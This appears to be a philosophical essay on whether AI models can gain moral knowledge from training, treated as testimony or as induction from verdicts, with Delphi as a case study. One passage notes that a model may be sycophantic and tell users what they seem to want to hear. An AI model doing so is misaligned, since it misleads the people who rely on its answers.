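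Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, gives the example of Kevin, a university teacher who asks his experienced colleague Lois whether to fail a student who has been having a hard time at home. She is in a hurry and writes back only that failing the student would be wrong. Harman thinks that Kevin now knows this, even if it would have been better for him to work it out himself.

Harman also proposes, speculatively, that true moral testimony can give knowledge but false moral testimony never justifies anyone in believing it. She argues that ordinary life supplies so much evidence for the moral truth that it always outweighs a false report. Our own pain, for example, is evidence that other people's pain matters. If she is right, models differ from people in this respect. When a text says that some people's suffering does not count, a model has no pain of its own to weigh against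 it, only other texts.

Some philosophers take an intermediate position. *A plea for moral deference* cites David Enoch both for defending deference and for calling it "fishy". These views are compatible, since needing to defer may reveal a fault in someone even when deferring is their best option. Fileva (2022) argues in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that all the major explanations of what is wrong with moral testimony fail, but that a moderate pessimism is still correct.

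Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore another middle position, on which testimony can never be a good basis for forming a moral judgement but can be a good reason to revise one. They compare it to splitting a restaurant bill. If you work out your share as £17.88 and the nine other diners all get £17.99, you should suspect you have made a mistake. In the same way, a friend's disagreement might make Eleanor less sure that eating meat is fine, or lead her to suspend judgement, but it would not entitle her to conclude that eating meat is wrong. Lee and his co-authors are unsure whether the position holds up, because they suspect that moral testimony may not work as a reason for revision in the way other testimony does.

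The view that testimony can only make someone less confident in a moral judgement they already hold would be hard to apply to models. A model has no moral judgements before pretraining, so there is nothing for testimony to revise. Feedback training does start with a model that already gives verdicts, but it can reverse a verdict rather than just lower the model's confidence in it.

### Whether training is testimony

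Even if the optimists about moral testimony are right, a model can gain moral knowledge this way only if its training counts as being told something. When Eleanor's friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, the friend asserts something, and Eleanor understands it and believes it because her friend said it. She presumably would not have believed it from someone she knew to be a fool. Models learn from web text, annotators' labels and written principles, and these sources meet those conditions to different degrees.

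Web text contains many assertions, such as a columnist's claim that a company treated its workers unfairly, but also novels, jokes and quoted lies, and a model in pretraining learns to predict them all in the same way. An annotator who reads about the nephew and marks his conduct "wrong" is at least close to asserting that it was wrong. An annotator who picks the better of two answers may not be making a moral claim, since one answer may simply have been clearer. A principle such as "do not deceive anyone" is an order, though it conveys that its author objects to deception. If the author explains why, the explanation consists of assertions.

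The columnist was not talking to the model, but this may not matter. In another of Lackey's cases, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn seems to learn it as well as you do. Lackey allows that words can be testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes them to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. Defenders of the "assurance view" think instead that a speaker who tells you something invites your trust, and that you gain a special kind of justification by recognising the invitation. Web text and labels don't meet that condition. But the condition may be too strict, because children cannot think about other people's intentions in such a complicated way until they are about five or six.

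Learning by testimony also requires the hearer to understand what the speaker says. A model starts pretraining with no language and has to learn one from the same text that contains the moral verdicts. So the earliest part of its training cannot be testimony, though the same is true of much that people say to babies. Preference labels usually reach the model only as a score, which leaves no sentence for it to understand. Written principles are the most like ordinary testimony in this respect, because they reach the model as words when its developers ask it to criticise its own answers against them.

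The hardest condition for a model to meet is that the hearer believes something because the speaker said so. When Eleanor hears a friend call something wrong, she moves from "my friend says it is wrong" to "it is wrong". Pretraining does not require a model to make that move. A model can predict what columnists will say about a company by learning how columnists write, and a verdict predictor only has to match its labels. Feedback training comes closer because it shapes the answers a model gives to users' questions, but the model only has to give answers that please the annotators.

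*How do LLMs give truthful answers* speculates that when a model answers immediately, without writing out any reasoning, it usually gives an answer because human texts gave it, not because it has weighed the evidence. If this is right, other people's words cause the model's answer, but this does not mean the model accepts their testimony, just as an advertising jingle can make someone hum a slogan without giving them a reason to believe it.

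*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but asserting it is absurd because someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The models mostly recognised that the sentences were odd. Their written reasoning pointed to a rule they had remembered, and they did not reach the judgement by reasoning about the speaker. The experiment examined how trained models read a sentence, not how training changes them, but it still counts against assuming that models treat what they read as testimony.

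Finally, a hearer needs some ability to discount unreliable speakers. Lackey's example is Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him. Lackey argues that Quinn does not know it, because he would have believed Kevin even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying.

Like Quinn, a model in pretraining cannot refuse a document, and each one changes it slightly. But it can learn from the rest of the text that some kinds of writer are often wrong, and it may then produce their claims only when continuing their kind of writing. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people say more consistently than who said it or what counted against it. If so, a model would keep the claims people pass on but lack much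 of what a careful hearer uses to assess them.

Labels give the model even less evidence about its sources, since a label typically comes with no information about the annotator. Only the developers can remove a careless annotator's work. A set of written principles comes from one source, so the model can compare it only with what it has already learned. Much of the discounting of unreliable testimony is therefore up to the developers, who choose the text, the annotators and the principles. Parents do something similar when they keep small children away from bad influences. If the developers choose well, the model's verdicts may be reliable, and on a reliability account that might be enough for knowledge, even though the model did not choose its sources.

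Training is therefore like testimony in some ways, but it is not a clear case of it. The resemblance supports the sceptic less than it might seem to, because Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, so someone who first heard a verdict from a friend and later saw the reason for it is no longer deferring. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) likewise distinguishes teaching by "transmission", which gives second-hand knowledge, from teaching by "propagation", which gives first-hand knowledge. A bare label can at best transmit moral knowledge, but a sermon or a principle that explains why deceiving people is wrong could propagate it, if the model takes up the explanation and uses it.

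### What a model inherits from speakers who disagree

Eleanor asked one friend, but a model learns from millions of people who contradict one another. Suppose it gives the verdict most of them would give. Whether this is better than listening to one of them depends on how they make their mistakes.

If three people each judge a certain kind of case correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441). If all three learned their morals from the same preacher and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If a prejudice in their society leaves each of them right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 21.6% of the time, even with independent mistakes. A model that averages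 many speakers could therefore judge better than most of them where their errors are independent, but it will repeat the errors that most of them share.

When people are divided on a question, such as whether eating meat is wrong, averaging their views may produce no verdict. The model's answer might be that some people think eating meat is wrong and others do not. That is true, and the model might know it, but this would be knowledge about what people think, not about whether eating meat is wrong.

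People can also agree on a verdict but disagree about its ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives investigating a theft. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, although their combined evidence does not support it. This is an objection to the view that a hearer inherits the speaker's evidence. Similarly, one person might condemn the nephew because he harmed his aunt, and another because he lied, whatever the harm. If both only label his act "wrong", their agreement is a reason to believe the verdict, but a model that learns from the labels does not inherit either ground.

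Averaging can even separate a verdict from the reasons that the model has learned. Suppose a doctor gives a frightened patient a misleadingly hopeful answer, and three annotators consider the case:

- The first thinks that the answer was a lie and that lying to patients is always wrong, so the doctor did wrong.
- The second agrees that it was a lie but thinks that such lies can be kind, so the doctor did nothing wrong.
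- The third thinks that lying to patients is always wrong but that this was not quite a lie, so again the doctor did nothing wrong.

Even if each annotator is consistent, most may think that a doctor lied, most may think that lying to patients is always wrong, and most may think that the doctor did nothing wrong. A model that learned the majority answer to each question would then be inconsistent, because its verdict on the doctor would conflict with the reasons it had learned to give.

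### Learning from a model that does not know

In Lackey's example, a creationist teacher gives her students knowledge of evolution that she lacks herself. A model could perhaps pass on moral knowledge in the same way. Suppose a woman asks a model whether her cousin did wrong, gets the answer that he did, and believes it. She might then know that he did wrong even if the model has no knowledge.

Some philosophers who think that testimony can only pass on existing knowledge have adjusted their view to account for the teacher, and now require only the first speaker in the chain to know, by some means other than testimony. The biologists behind the teacher's textbooks meet this condition, and many of the people behind a model's training text presumably do too. But the teacher got her lesson from particular books, whereas a model combines text from so many writers that it may be impossible to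 trace its answer to anyone who knew. This matters less for Lackey, who does not require even the first speaker to know.

One objection is that a model cannot testify, because it does not intend to tell anyone anything. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) notes that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, and assumes that present AI systems have none. Bell recommends treating them as if they were human testifiers when this helps to answer a question, without supposing that they are. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that current language models can make assertions, but adds that they can transmit knowledge in another way.

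We can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it asserts nothing. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) contrasts such "mere sources of information" with informants, whose statements we treat as testimony, and argues that people already treat AI systems as informants about facts and reasoning. If a model is more like a thermometer, the daughter can still learn from it, but she probably needs some evidence that it works, because the non-reductionist's presumption in favour of what people tell us may not extend to instruments.

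A more serious objection is that this evidence may be hard to get. The teacher would presumably give any class the same lesson, but a model may be sycophantic and tell users what they seem to want to hear. Bell mentions this as a reason to question our reliance on such systems. If the nephew had asked, and described himself as desperate and his aunt as rich and mean, a sycophantic model might have excused him. The daughter would then have got a true answer only because she asked from her side. On a controversial question she would also be in Eleanor's position, since another model might well have told her the opposite.

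Pessimists will add that she is just using Google Morals. On an Unusability view, she may have gained moral knowledge but should not be content to rely on it. She can address this by asking the model why her cousin did wrong. If the answer is that he invented an operation to get her mother's savings, she can see for herself that this made his act wrong, and she no longer needs to rely on the model for the verdict. This works even if the lie played no part in how the model reached its verdict.

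## Moral knowledge by induction from verdicts

When the daughter asks a model about her cousin, nobody has told it whether he did wrong, and its training text contains no verdict on him because nobody had written about the case before she asked. If the model knows that he did wrong, it may know this by induction from verdicts on other people's conduct. The verdict predictor is the purest example because its only evidence is such verdicts.

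### Two inductions

Suppose a system has seen many descriptions of swindles, each with the verdict "wrong" beside it. Two different inferences are possible:

- People have called acts like this wrong, so they will call this act wrong.
- Acts like this have been wrong, so this act is wrong.

The first conclusion is about people. An anthropologist might always predict correctly which marriages a village will condemn without thinking that any of them is wrong. Only the second inference could give knowledge that an act is wrong.

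To draw moral conclusions from people's verdicts, we have to assume that the verdicts are mostly right. We can assume that people were right about the old cases and generalise from those, or we can predict what they would say about the new case and assume that they would be right about that. These methods can lead to different answers. Suppose annotators judge ordinary swindlers correctly but always forgive famous footballers, and a famous footballer cheats a fan out of her savings. We would conclude that he did wrong if we generalised from the ordinary swindles, but that he didn't if we predicted the annotators' verdict and trusted it.

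A verdict predictor has no such premise about how reliable people are. On a reliability account of knowledge, this may not matter as long as the people who supplied the verdicts were mostly right. On a justification account, the model needs some reason to think they were, and it is hard to see how it could get one from descriptions and verdicts alone.

Induction, unlike testimony, doesn't require us to trust anyone about the new case. Eleanor relies on her friend's opinion about eating meat, whereas a predictor can give a verdict on a swindle that nobody has considered yet. Induction can also correct a bad verdict. If one careless annotator marks a swindle "fine" and hundreds of others mark similar swindles "wrong", the pattern outweighs the mistake. Someone who relied only on the careless annotator would have accepted the mistake.

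But a verdict predictor still depends on other people for the verdict on every case in its sample. By contrast, when we infer from her neighbours that Cruella from Evil Street is probably bad, we have met those neighbours and judged them for ourselves.

### What training rewards

A verdict predictor reads a description and gives a probability to each possible verdict. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give the usual formula for the penalty that training tries to reduce:

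penalty = −Σ log p(verdict | description)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the verdict people gave, and the sum covers all the training cases. Using natural logarithms, the penalty for a case is about 0.04 if the model assigned that verdict a probability of 96%, and about 3.2 if it assigned 4%.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the verdict is true. As Talat and colleagues point out, we could at most expect such a model's answers to match a poll of the people who supplied the verdicts, taken when they supplied them. If those people make a predictable mistake, as the annotators do about footballers, training rewards the model for making it too. So the model is trained to perform the first induction, and this produces true moral verdicts only to the extent that people's verdicts are true.

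### Secret frauds and surprise parties

Even if every verdict in the data is correct, a predictor may learn the wrong pattern. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 cases. They label 480 secret frauds "wrong" and 500 open, honest acts "fine". The other 20 are surprise parties, which are secret but harmless, and the annotators label these "fine" too. The table shows how two simple rules classify these cases, as well as open frauds such as selling coloured water as medicine to a crowd.

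| Kind of act | Training cases | Correct verdict | "Secret, so wrong" | "Deceives for gain, so wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret fraud | 480 | wrong | right | right |
| Open and honest act | 500 | fine | right | right |
| Surprise party | 20 | fine | mistaken | right |
| Open fraud | 0 | wrong | mistaken | right |

On the training cases, the secrecy rule scores 98% and the deceit rule scores 100%. Training will push the model towards the deceit rule, mostly because of the surprise parties. A model that can detect only secrecy does best by giving "wrong" a probability of 96% for every secret act, since 480 of the 500 secret acts are frauds. Its total penalty is about 84. The surprise parties account for about 64 of that, although they make up only 2% of the cases. A model that detects deceit for gain can reduce the penalty to almost nothing.

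Without the surprise parties, both rules score 100% on the remaining 980 cases, so the data support them equally. The model may well learn whichever is easier. That could be the secrecy rule, since a few phrases such as "without telling anyone" might be enough to detect secrecy.

Suppose the model is then given new cases that are all either surprise parties or open frauds. The secrecy rule classifies every party as wrong and every fraud as acceptable, so it scores zero, while the deceit rule still scores 100%. Developers would not have found the problem by testing the model on held-out examples from the same collection, because those would have included no surprise parties or open frauds either.

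Including the parties does not completely solve the problem. The rule "secret and no cake, so wrong" might also score 100% on the original 1,000 cases, but it clears open frauds and condemns an anonymous gift to a hospital. More varied cases would rule this out, but there will always be some other rule that fits all the cases so far and fails on the next one. (The deceit rule isn't perfect either, since it condemns bluffing at poker, and those who believe in shapelessness doubt that there is a correct rule of this kind to find.)

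### Delphi as a test case

Jiang and colleagues assembled Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing collections. The largest supplied over 80% of the examples in which Delphi had to judge a described act. Its 104,000 situations came from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5am. The Norm Bank's total of 1.7 million examples is a little misleading, because many of them reword others.

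Delphi's 92.8% accuracy is an average over two kinds of question, based on crowdworkers' votes on whether a sample of its answers were plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% was scored differently, and GPT-3 saw no worked examples. With 30 examples in its prompt and the same kind of scoring as Delphi, it reached 82.8%. When the choice was only between "bad" and "not bad", Delphi scored 93.5%, while a system that always gave the most common answer would have scored 66.1%. Delphi had clearly learned something, but its accuracy fell to 80.4% when it also had to separate good acts from merely permissible ones.

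All these figures come from held-back examples, so they cannot rule out a shortcut like the secrecy rule. (Later evaluations of general language models have a similar weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that these evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios.) Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi got 88.7% of these right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds that Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's when the details changed. This suggests that Delphi had learned more than a few crude associations.

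But Delphi had also learned some crude associations. It classed torturing a cat in secret as "cruel", but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as "okay". Genocide was also "okay" "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues explain that harmless phrases which usually go with good actions can flip Delphi's verdict on a bad one. This is the same problem as the missing surprise parties. Most things that create jobs are fine, and the crowdworkers presumably had little reason to write about atrocities with economic benefits. Delphi also handled numbers badly. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and its verdict became negative only at $15 billion.

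*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) also gives some evidence about whose verdicts Delphi had learned to predict. It tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, and personal autonomy above community and religion. Younger Americans tend to have similar priorities, and US crowdworkers are younger than average. So Delphi seems to have been fairly good at the first induction, for one group of people.

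It is less clear how much of this Delphi learned from the verdicts themselves. It reached 86.9% accuracy after training on just 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400. Much of its ability must have come from the language model it was built on.

### Whether an average of opinions can be correct

In their first response to Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues object that the model treats the average opinion as though it were correct. They discuss a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way, because we can check the weight of an ox, while a moral question has no single answer that we can verify. They also point out that in some parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, and that a model trained on their judgements could inherit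 the prejudice.

The Roma example seems to me the better argument. A moral verdict may be true or false even if we cannot check it by weighing something. Talat and colleagues themselves say that discrimination against Roma is unethical, even where the majority favours it. This makes sense only if a majority can be mistaken, and then the average opinion can be mistaken too.

Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They say that Delphi only describes what people think, much like the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981 without endorsing the answers. They add that anyone who believes in objective moral truth could compare Delphi to a crowd guessing the number of marbles in a jar, whose average guess may be better than most individual ones. They do not take a position on whether this comparison is right. They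 also deny that contradictory verdicts are a bad starting point, since moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

The comparison with marbles works only if people's mistakes tend to cancel out, and shared prejudices don't. The comparison with a survey is more convincing, but it doesn't support any claim to moral knowledge, because a system that only describes opinion makes only the first induction. Talat and colleagues doubt that Delphi can be purely descriptive, because passing a moral judgement is never just a description. Delphi's answer is simply "It's wrong", whereas a survey would report that most respondents think so. A user who takes Delphi's answer as a verdict on the act has to assume that the crowdworkers were right.

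The 2025 journal version is more careful, describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants and noting that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white. The earlier revision said Delphi gave the "correct" judgement 92.8% of the time, whereas the journal version says Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-4, without worked examples, scored only 79.5%. GPT-4 may just have been worse at predicting how these crowdworkers would answer, though if the labels were the moral truth, it would be a worse judge of right and wrong than Delphi.

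Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained on opinions needs some correction from moral principles. They tested Delphi on 8,094 statements about human rights, covering 38 rights and 213 groups of people. It rejected 1.3% of them, and did worst on groups such as the poor and the homeless. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%, so some of the original errors may have been predictions about how the world treats these people. They also built a version that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert and looks for the most consistent overall judgement. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on deliberately difficult cases but 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. We should expect some loss there because a system that corrects the crowd will agree with it less often, but the rules may also have introduced mistakes.

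### The objection from origins

Jiang and colleagues defend their use of human rights as a standard but acknowledge that it excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. If those people had supplied the training data, the same kind of model would have approved of slavery. According to the objection from origins, a model that now condemns slavery therefore doesn't know that slavery is wrong, since it condemns it only because of whose writings it happened to learn from.

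The model would almost certainly have approved. A verdict predictor learns to give whatever verdicts its data contain, and general language models seem to pick up the outlook of their texts similarly. Researchers have recently trained several models only on old writing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two that learned from Polish text published before 1918. When the researchers gave them "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stock antisemitic figure of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented numbers. But this prompt makes prejudiced text more likely, and after a neutral opening the larger model produced an ordinary birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly reports that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

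These models don't provide a direct test of the case of slavery. The earliest cutoff among the English models that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares is 1875, and abolitionists had been publishing for about a century by then. A good experiment would compare two models that differ only in their training text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a suitable pair, a model trained on English text from before 1931 and a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of computation. If the two gave different answers to a moral question, the difference in their training text would be the obvious explanation.

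Even so, the objection seems to prove too much. Most of us would probably have approved of slavery if slaveholders had raised us, just as we would have believed that the earth is flat if Williamson's flat-earthers had raised us. If we couldn't know something because a different upbringing would have taught us otherwise, we would know very little about anything.

Perhaps the objection needs a more precise account of what knowledge requires. One possible requirement is safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended another, sensitivity, which means that the believer would not have held the belief if it had been false.

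#### Safety

A developer training a model on the web today could not easily have produced one that learned only from slaveholders, because they would have had to throw away nearly all of the text. It may also be hard to bring back an old outlook once a model has learned from modern text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write in a consistent period style. They tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text. Their experiment tested style rather than moral verdicts, so it is only weak evidence that a model trained only on slaveholders' text is a fairly remote possibility.

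However, whether a verdict is safe depends on how we describe the method that produced it. The method "learn from whatever your society writes" has often led to false verdicts on slavery, while "learn from a broad collection of text written after two centuries of argument about slavery" could not easily have done so. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has no agreed solution. The same problem arises for people. A child's method might be described as "believe what your parents say" or "believe what well-informed parents say", and the first is much less reliable. Whichever kind of description we choose, we should use it for both people and models.

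Safety explains why the objection is stronger for some verdicts than for others. A model trained on the verdicts of crowdworkers from one part of Europe could easily have been trained on those of crowdworkers from another part, with different views about Roma. Its verdict on discrimination might therefore be true only because of where its developers recruited. The verdict on the nephew is much safer, because slaveholders also condemned people who swindled their aunts, although they might have excused the nephew if his victim had been enslaved.

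Talat and colleagues worry more generally that later generations will probably see some of our moral views as we see those of the past. This is an induction from the history of moral opinion. It is a good reason to think that the texts we train models on contain serious moral mistakes, and so to trust models less on questions where our society may have a blind spot. But we can't use it to identify which of our verdicts are mistaken, and it is hardly a reason to doubt that fraud is wrong.

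#### Sensitivity

The objection from origins concerns what a model would say if its training had been different and slavery were still wrong, whereas sensitivity concerns what it would say if its method were the same and slavery were not wrong. The second case is hard to make sense of, because if slavery is wrong because of what it does to people, it is wrong in every situation in which it does those things. On the usual understanding of such conditionals, a belief that could not have been false passes the sensitivity test automatically, so the test tells us nothing. One might reply that people would have written the same things even if slavery had somehow been permissible, but that would count against everyone's moral beliefs, not just a model's.

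Sensitivity is more useful for particular acts, because we can vary the facts that made them wrong. If the nephew had really needed an operation and quietly asked his aunt for help, a model that follows the secrecy rule would still have labeled his act wrong. Its verdict on the actual case is therefore insensitive as well as unsafe. A model that responds to deceit for gain would not have labeled the act wrong. Neither result depends on what the model would have output if slaveholders had written its training text.

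#### Outgrowing one's training

A verdict predictor is still worse off than a person in one way, since people can come to reject the moral verdicts of their own society. Some who grew up in slaveholding societies came to see that slavery was wrong. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote that escaping a universal belief of one's age could take "an extraordinary effort of genius and courage". People who manage it usually have reasons, such as what they have seen slavery do to the people it enslaves.

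Training gives a verdict predictor no incentive to agree with a minority that is right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 annotators call slavery fine and five call it wrong. The average penalty per verdict is lowest, at about 0.2, if the model gives "fine" a probability of 95%. It rises to about 2.8 if the model gives "wrong" 95% instead. The dissenters may have excellent arguments, but the training data contains only their verdicts, which look just like the mistakes of careless annotators. A general language model trained on the same society's books would at least have the dissenters' arguments in its training text.

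## Whether moral categories have a pattern that can be learned

A verdict predictor can go beyond its examples only if the acts people call wrong have something in common that it can detect. "Deceives for gain" was an attempt to describe what frauds have in common without using moral words, but it also covers bluffing at poker, which is not fraud. Some philosophers suspect that every such attempt will fail because moral concepts are shapeless, meaning that the acts they cover share no pattern that can be described in nonmoral terms. If they are right, it is unclear what a model could learn from old cases that would apply to new ones.

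### Cruelty and the outsider

Much of the debate concerns thick concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes examples from Margaret Little. It might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease a sensitive person, or to hold a party and forget to invite someone. "Causes suffering" fits all of these, but it also fits a spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into a patient's back for the patient's own good. "Causes suffering for no good reason" fits better, but whether a reason is good is an evaluative question.

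Simon Kirchin gives a case in which extra details keep changing the moral judgment. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel. Refusing might be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing might be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

In 1981, John McDowell asked whether an outsider could learn such a concept. An outsider here is someone who does not understand its evaluative point, which in this case means not understanding why people object to cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

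1. If some non-evaluative description fitted all and only the cruel acts, an outsider could learn to apply "cruel" correctly to new cases.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. So there is no such description.

McDowell denies that supervenience guarantees a pattern among cruel acts. Supervenience requires a cruel act to differ from one that is not cruel in some way besides its cruelty, but he argues that cruel acts need not have anything else in common.

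The weak point is step 2. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that an outsider might fail either because there is no non-evaluative pattern to find or because the pattern is too difficult to detect without making the insiders' evaluations. A human outsider fails in both cases, but a network can compare millions of cases and pick up regularities that no person would notice, so it might be able to learn a pattern that is merely difficult to detect.

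McDowell claimed only to have removed a prejudice against the idea that moral concepts are shapeless, not to have proved it, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the later literature. Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness has much to do with evaluation. It is just as hard to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and philosophers have trouble defining even "horse" or "red". Networks trained on photographs recognise horses well without a definition, so not having a definition of cruelty does not show that a model could not learn to recognise it.

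### Williams's sympathetic observer

Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), agreed that people need to grasp the point of such a concept to apply it to new cases, but he did not think they had to share the values behind it. He imagined a sympathetic observer, rather like an anthropologist, who follows how a community uses a concept and can predict what its members will say next, without adopting the concept himself. For example, an atheist who grew up in a religious family may know which jokes his parents would call blasphemous.

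Whether this contradicts McDowell depends on how little someone must understand to count as an outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot even imagine holding the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". Williams's observer can do this, so he is not an outsider in that sense.

A model that used "blasphemous" correctly might care about blasphemy, as the parents do, or only understand why they care, as their son does. It might also do neither, and have only found a pattern in the acts to which people apply the word. McDowell's argument implies that this third case is impossible.

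### Whether we could learn moral words without a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern, because otherwise we could not have learned moral words ourselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. We learn words such as "cruel" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. We can then apply them to new cases, and we do so fairly consistently.
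3. This ability would be a mystery if the cases had nothing in common.
4. So they do have something in common, and we have picked it up, even if nobody can state it.

They also point out that our verdicts closely follow descriptive information. Suppose we think someone was wrong to break a promise. If we then learn that breaking it saved a life, we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

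The pattern could be complicated. Wittgenstein argued that no feature is common to all games, which are linked only by overlapping similarities. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012), Jackson, Pettit and Smith would reply that if every game has at least one of a certain list of features, then all games share the property of having at least one of them.

Tsu defends shapelessness against this argument with several objections. One, from Jay Garfield, is that our minds are so limited that any pattern we had learned would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has produced one. This objection looks weaker now that trained networks regularly learn patterns that nobody can write down, since people may learn such patterns too.

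Another objection draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird more quickly than they do a penguin. This suggests that we learn "bird" from the features of typical birds, not from anything all birds share. But someone who judges new cases by their resemblance to typical ones is still using a kind of pattern. If we learn "cruel" this way, a model could too.

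Tsu takes one objection from McDowell, who thinks the cases may be united by how we respond to them. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls it that.

This may explain how people who share a way of life come to agree about new cases. A model might still have something to learn, because people's responses may be regular enough to predict. But a model that had learned only how people respond could predict which acts they would call cruel without having found anything that makes those acts cruel. It would be like the anthropologist who can predict which marriages a village will condemn.

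So Jackson, Pettit and Smith make it likely that there is something to learn. But to refute shapelessness, they would need to show that this is a non-evaluative feature shared by all and only cruel acts, and they have not done so.

### Features that change sides

Particularists think good moral judgement does not depend on principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most far-reaching defensible version perhaps allows for some moral principles but treats them as crutches at best.

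The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* describes his example of returning something you have borrowed. This is usually good, but not if you find out that the lender had stolen it. A generalist, who thinks that moral judgement depends on principles, might say that returning a borrowed item always counts in an act's favour, but that the theft outweighs it here. Dancy would say that returning the item to a thief does not count in the act's favour at all.

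Features that change sides defeat one simple kind of learner. Suppose it gives each act a score and classes the act as right if the score is above zero and wrong if it is below. Every act starts with b points. The learner adds r points if you return the thing to the lender and s points if the lender had stolen it. (Any of these numbers can be negative.) To classify the following four acts correctly, it would need these scores:

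| Act | Correct verdict | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Returning it to an honest lender | right | b + r > 0 |
| Keeping it from an honest lender | wrong | b < 0 |
| Returning it to a thief | wrong | b + r + s < 0 |
| Keeping it from a thief | right | b + s > 0 |

The scores of the two right acts add up to 2b + r + s, which must be above zero. The scores of the two wrong acts add up to the same sum, which would have to be below zero, so no choice of points works.

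A network with a hidden layer, which is a set of units between its input and its output, can solve the problem because a hidden unit can respond to a combination of features, such as returning something to a thief. So a feature that counts for an act in some cases and against it in others does not prevent a network from learning moral verdicts, as long as the variation is regular. Particularists may reply that no finite set of principles could cover all the ways in which context matters. In that case a finite network will eventually make a mistake, but so will people, because their brains are finite too.

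In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from examples, but denies that the examples must be similar in a way that only a generalist can accept. He also suggests that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles.

### Churchland's prototypes and Guarini's network

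Paul Churchland, in *Rules*, similarly argues that moral knowledge in the brain consists of trained connections between brain cells, which let us recognise a new situation as a case of a familiar kind, or "prototype". He describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke and so could no longer understand any rule, but could still comfort an upset child and share out pastries fairly.

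In another of Churchland's examples, a schoolchild sees Johnny quietly take a banana from a lunch bag beside Michael and immediately recognises this as theft. Churchland admits that the child could be wrong, since Michael might have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. Johnny taking back his own banana looks exactly like Johnny stealing Michael's to someone who missed the earlier theft. So recognising prototypes gives reliable verdicts only if the learner also knows the relevant facts, such as who owns the banana.

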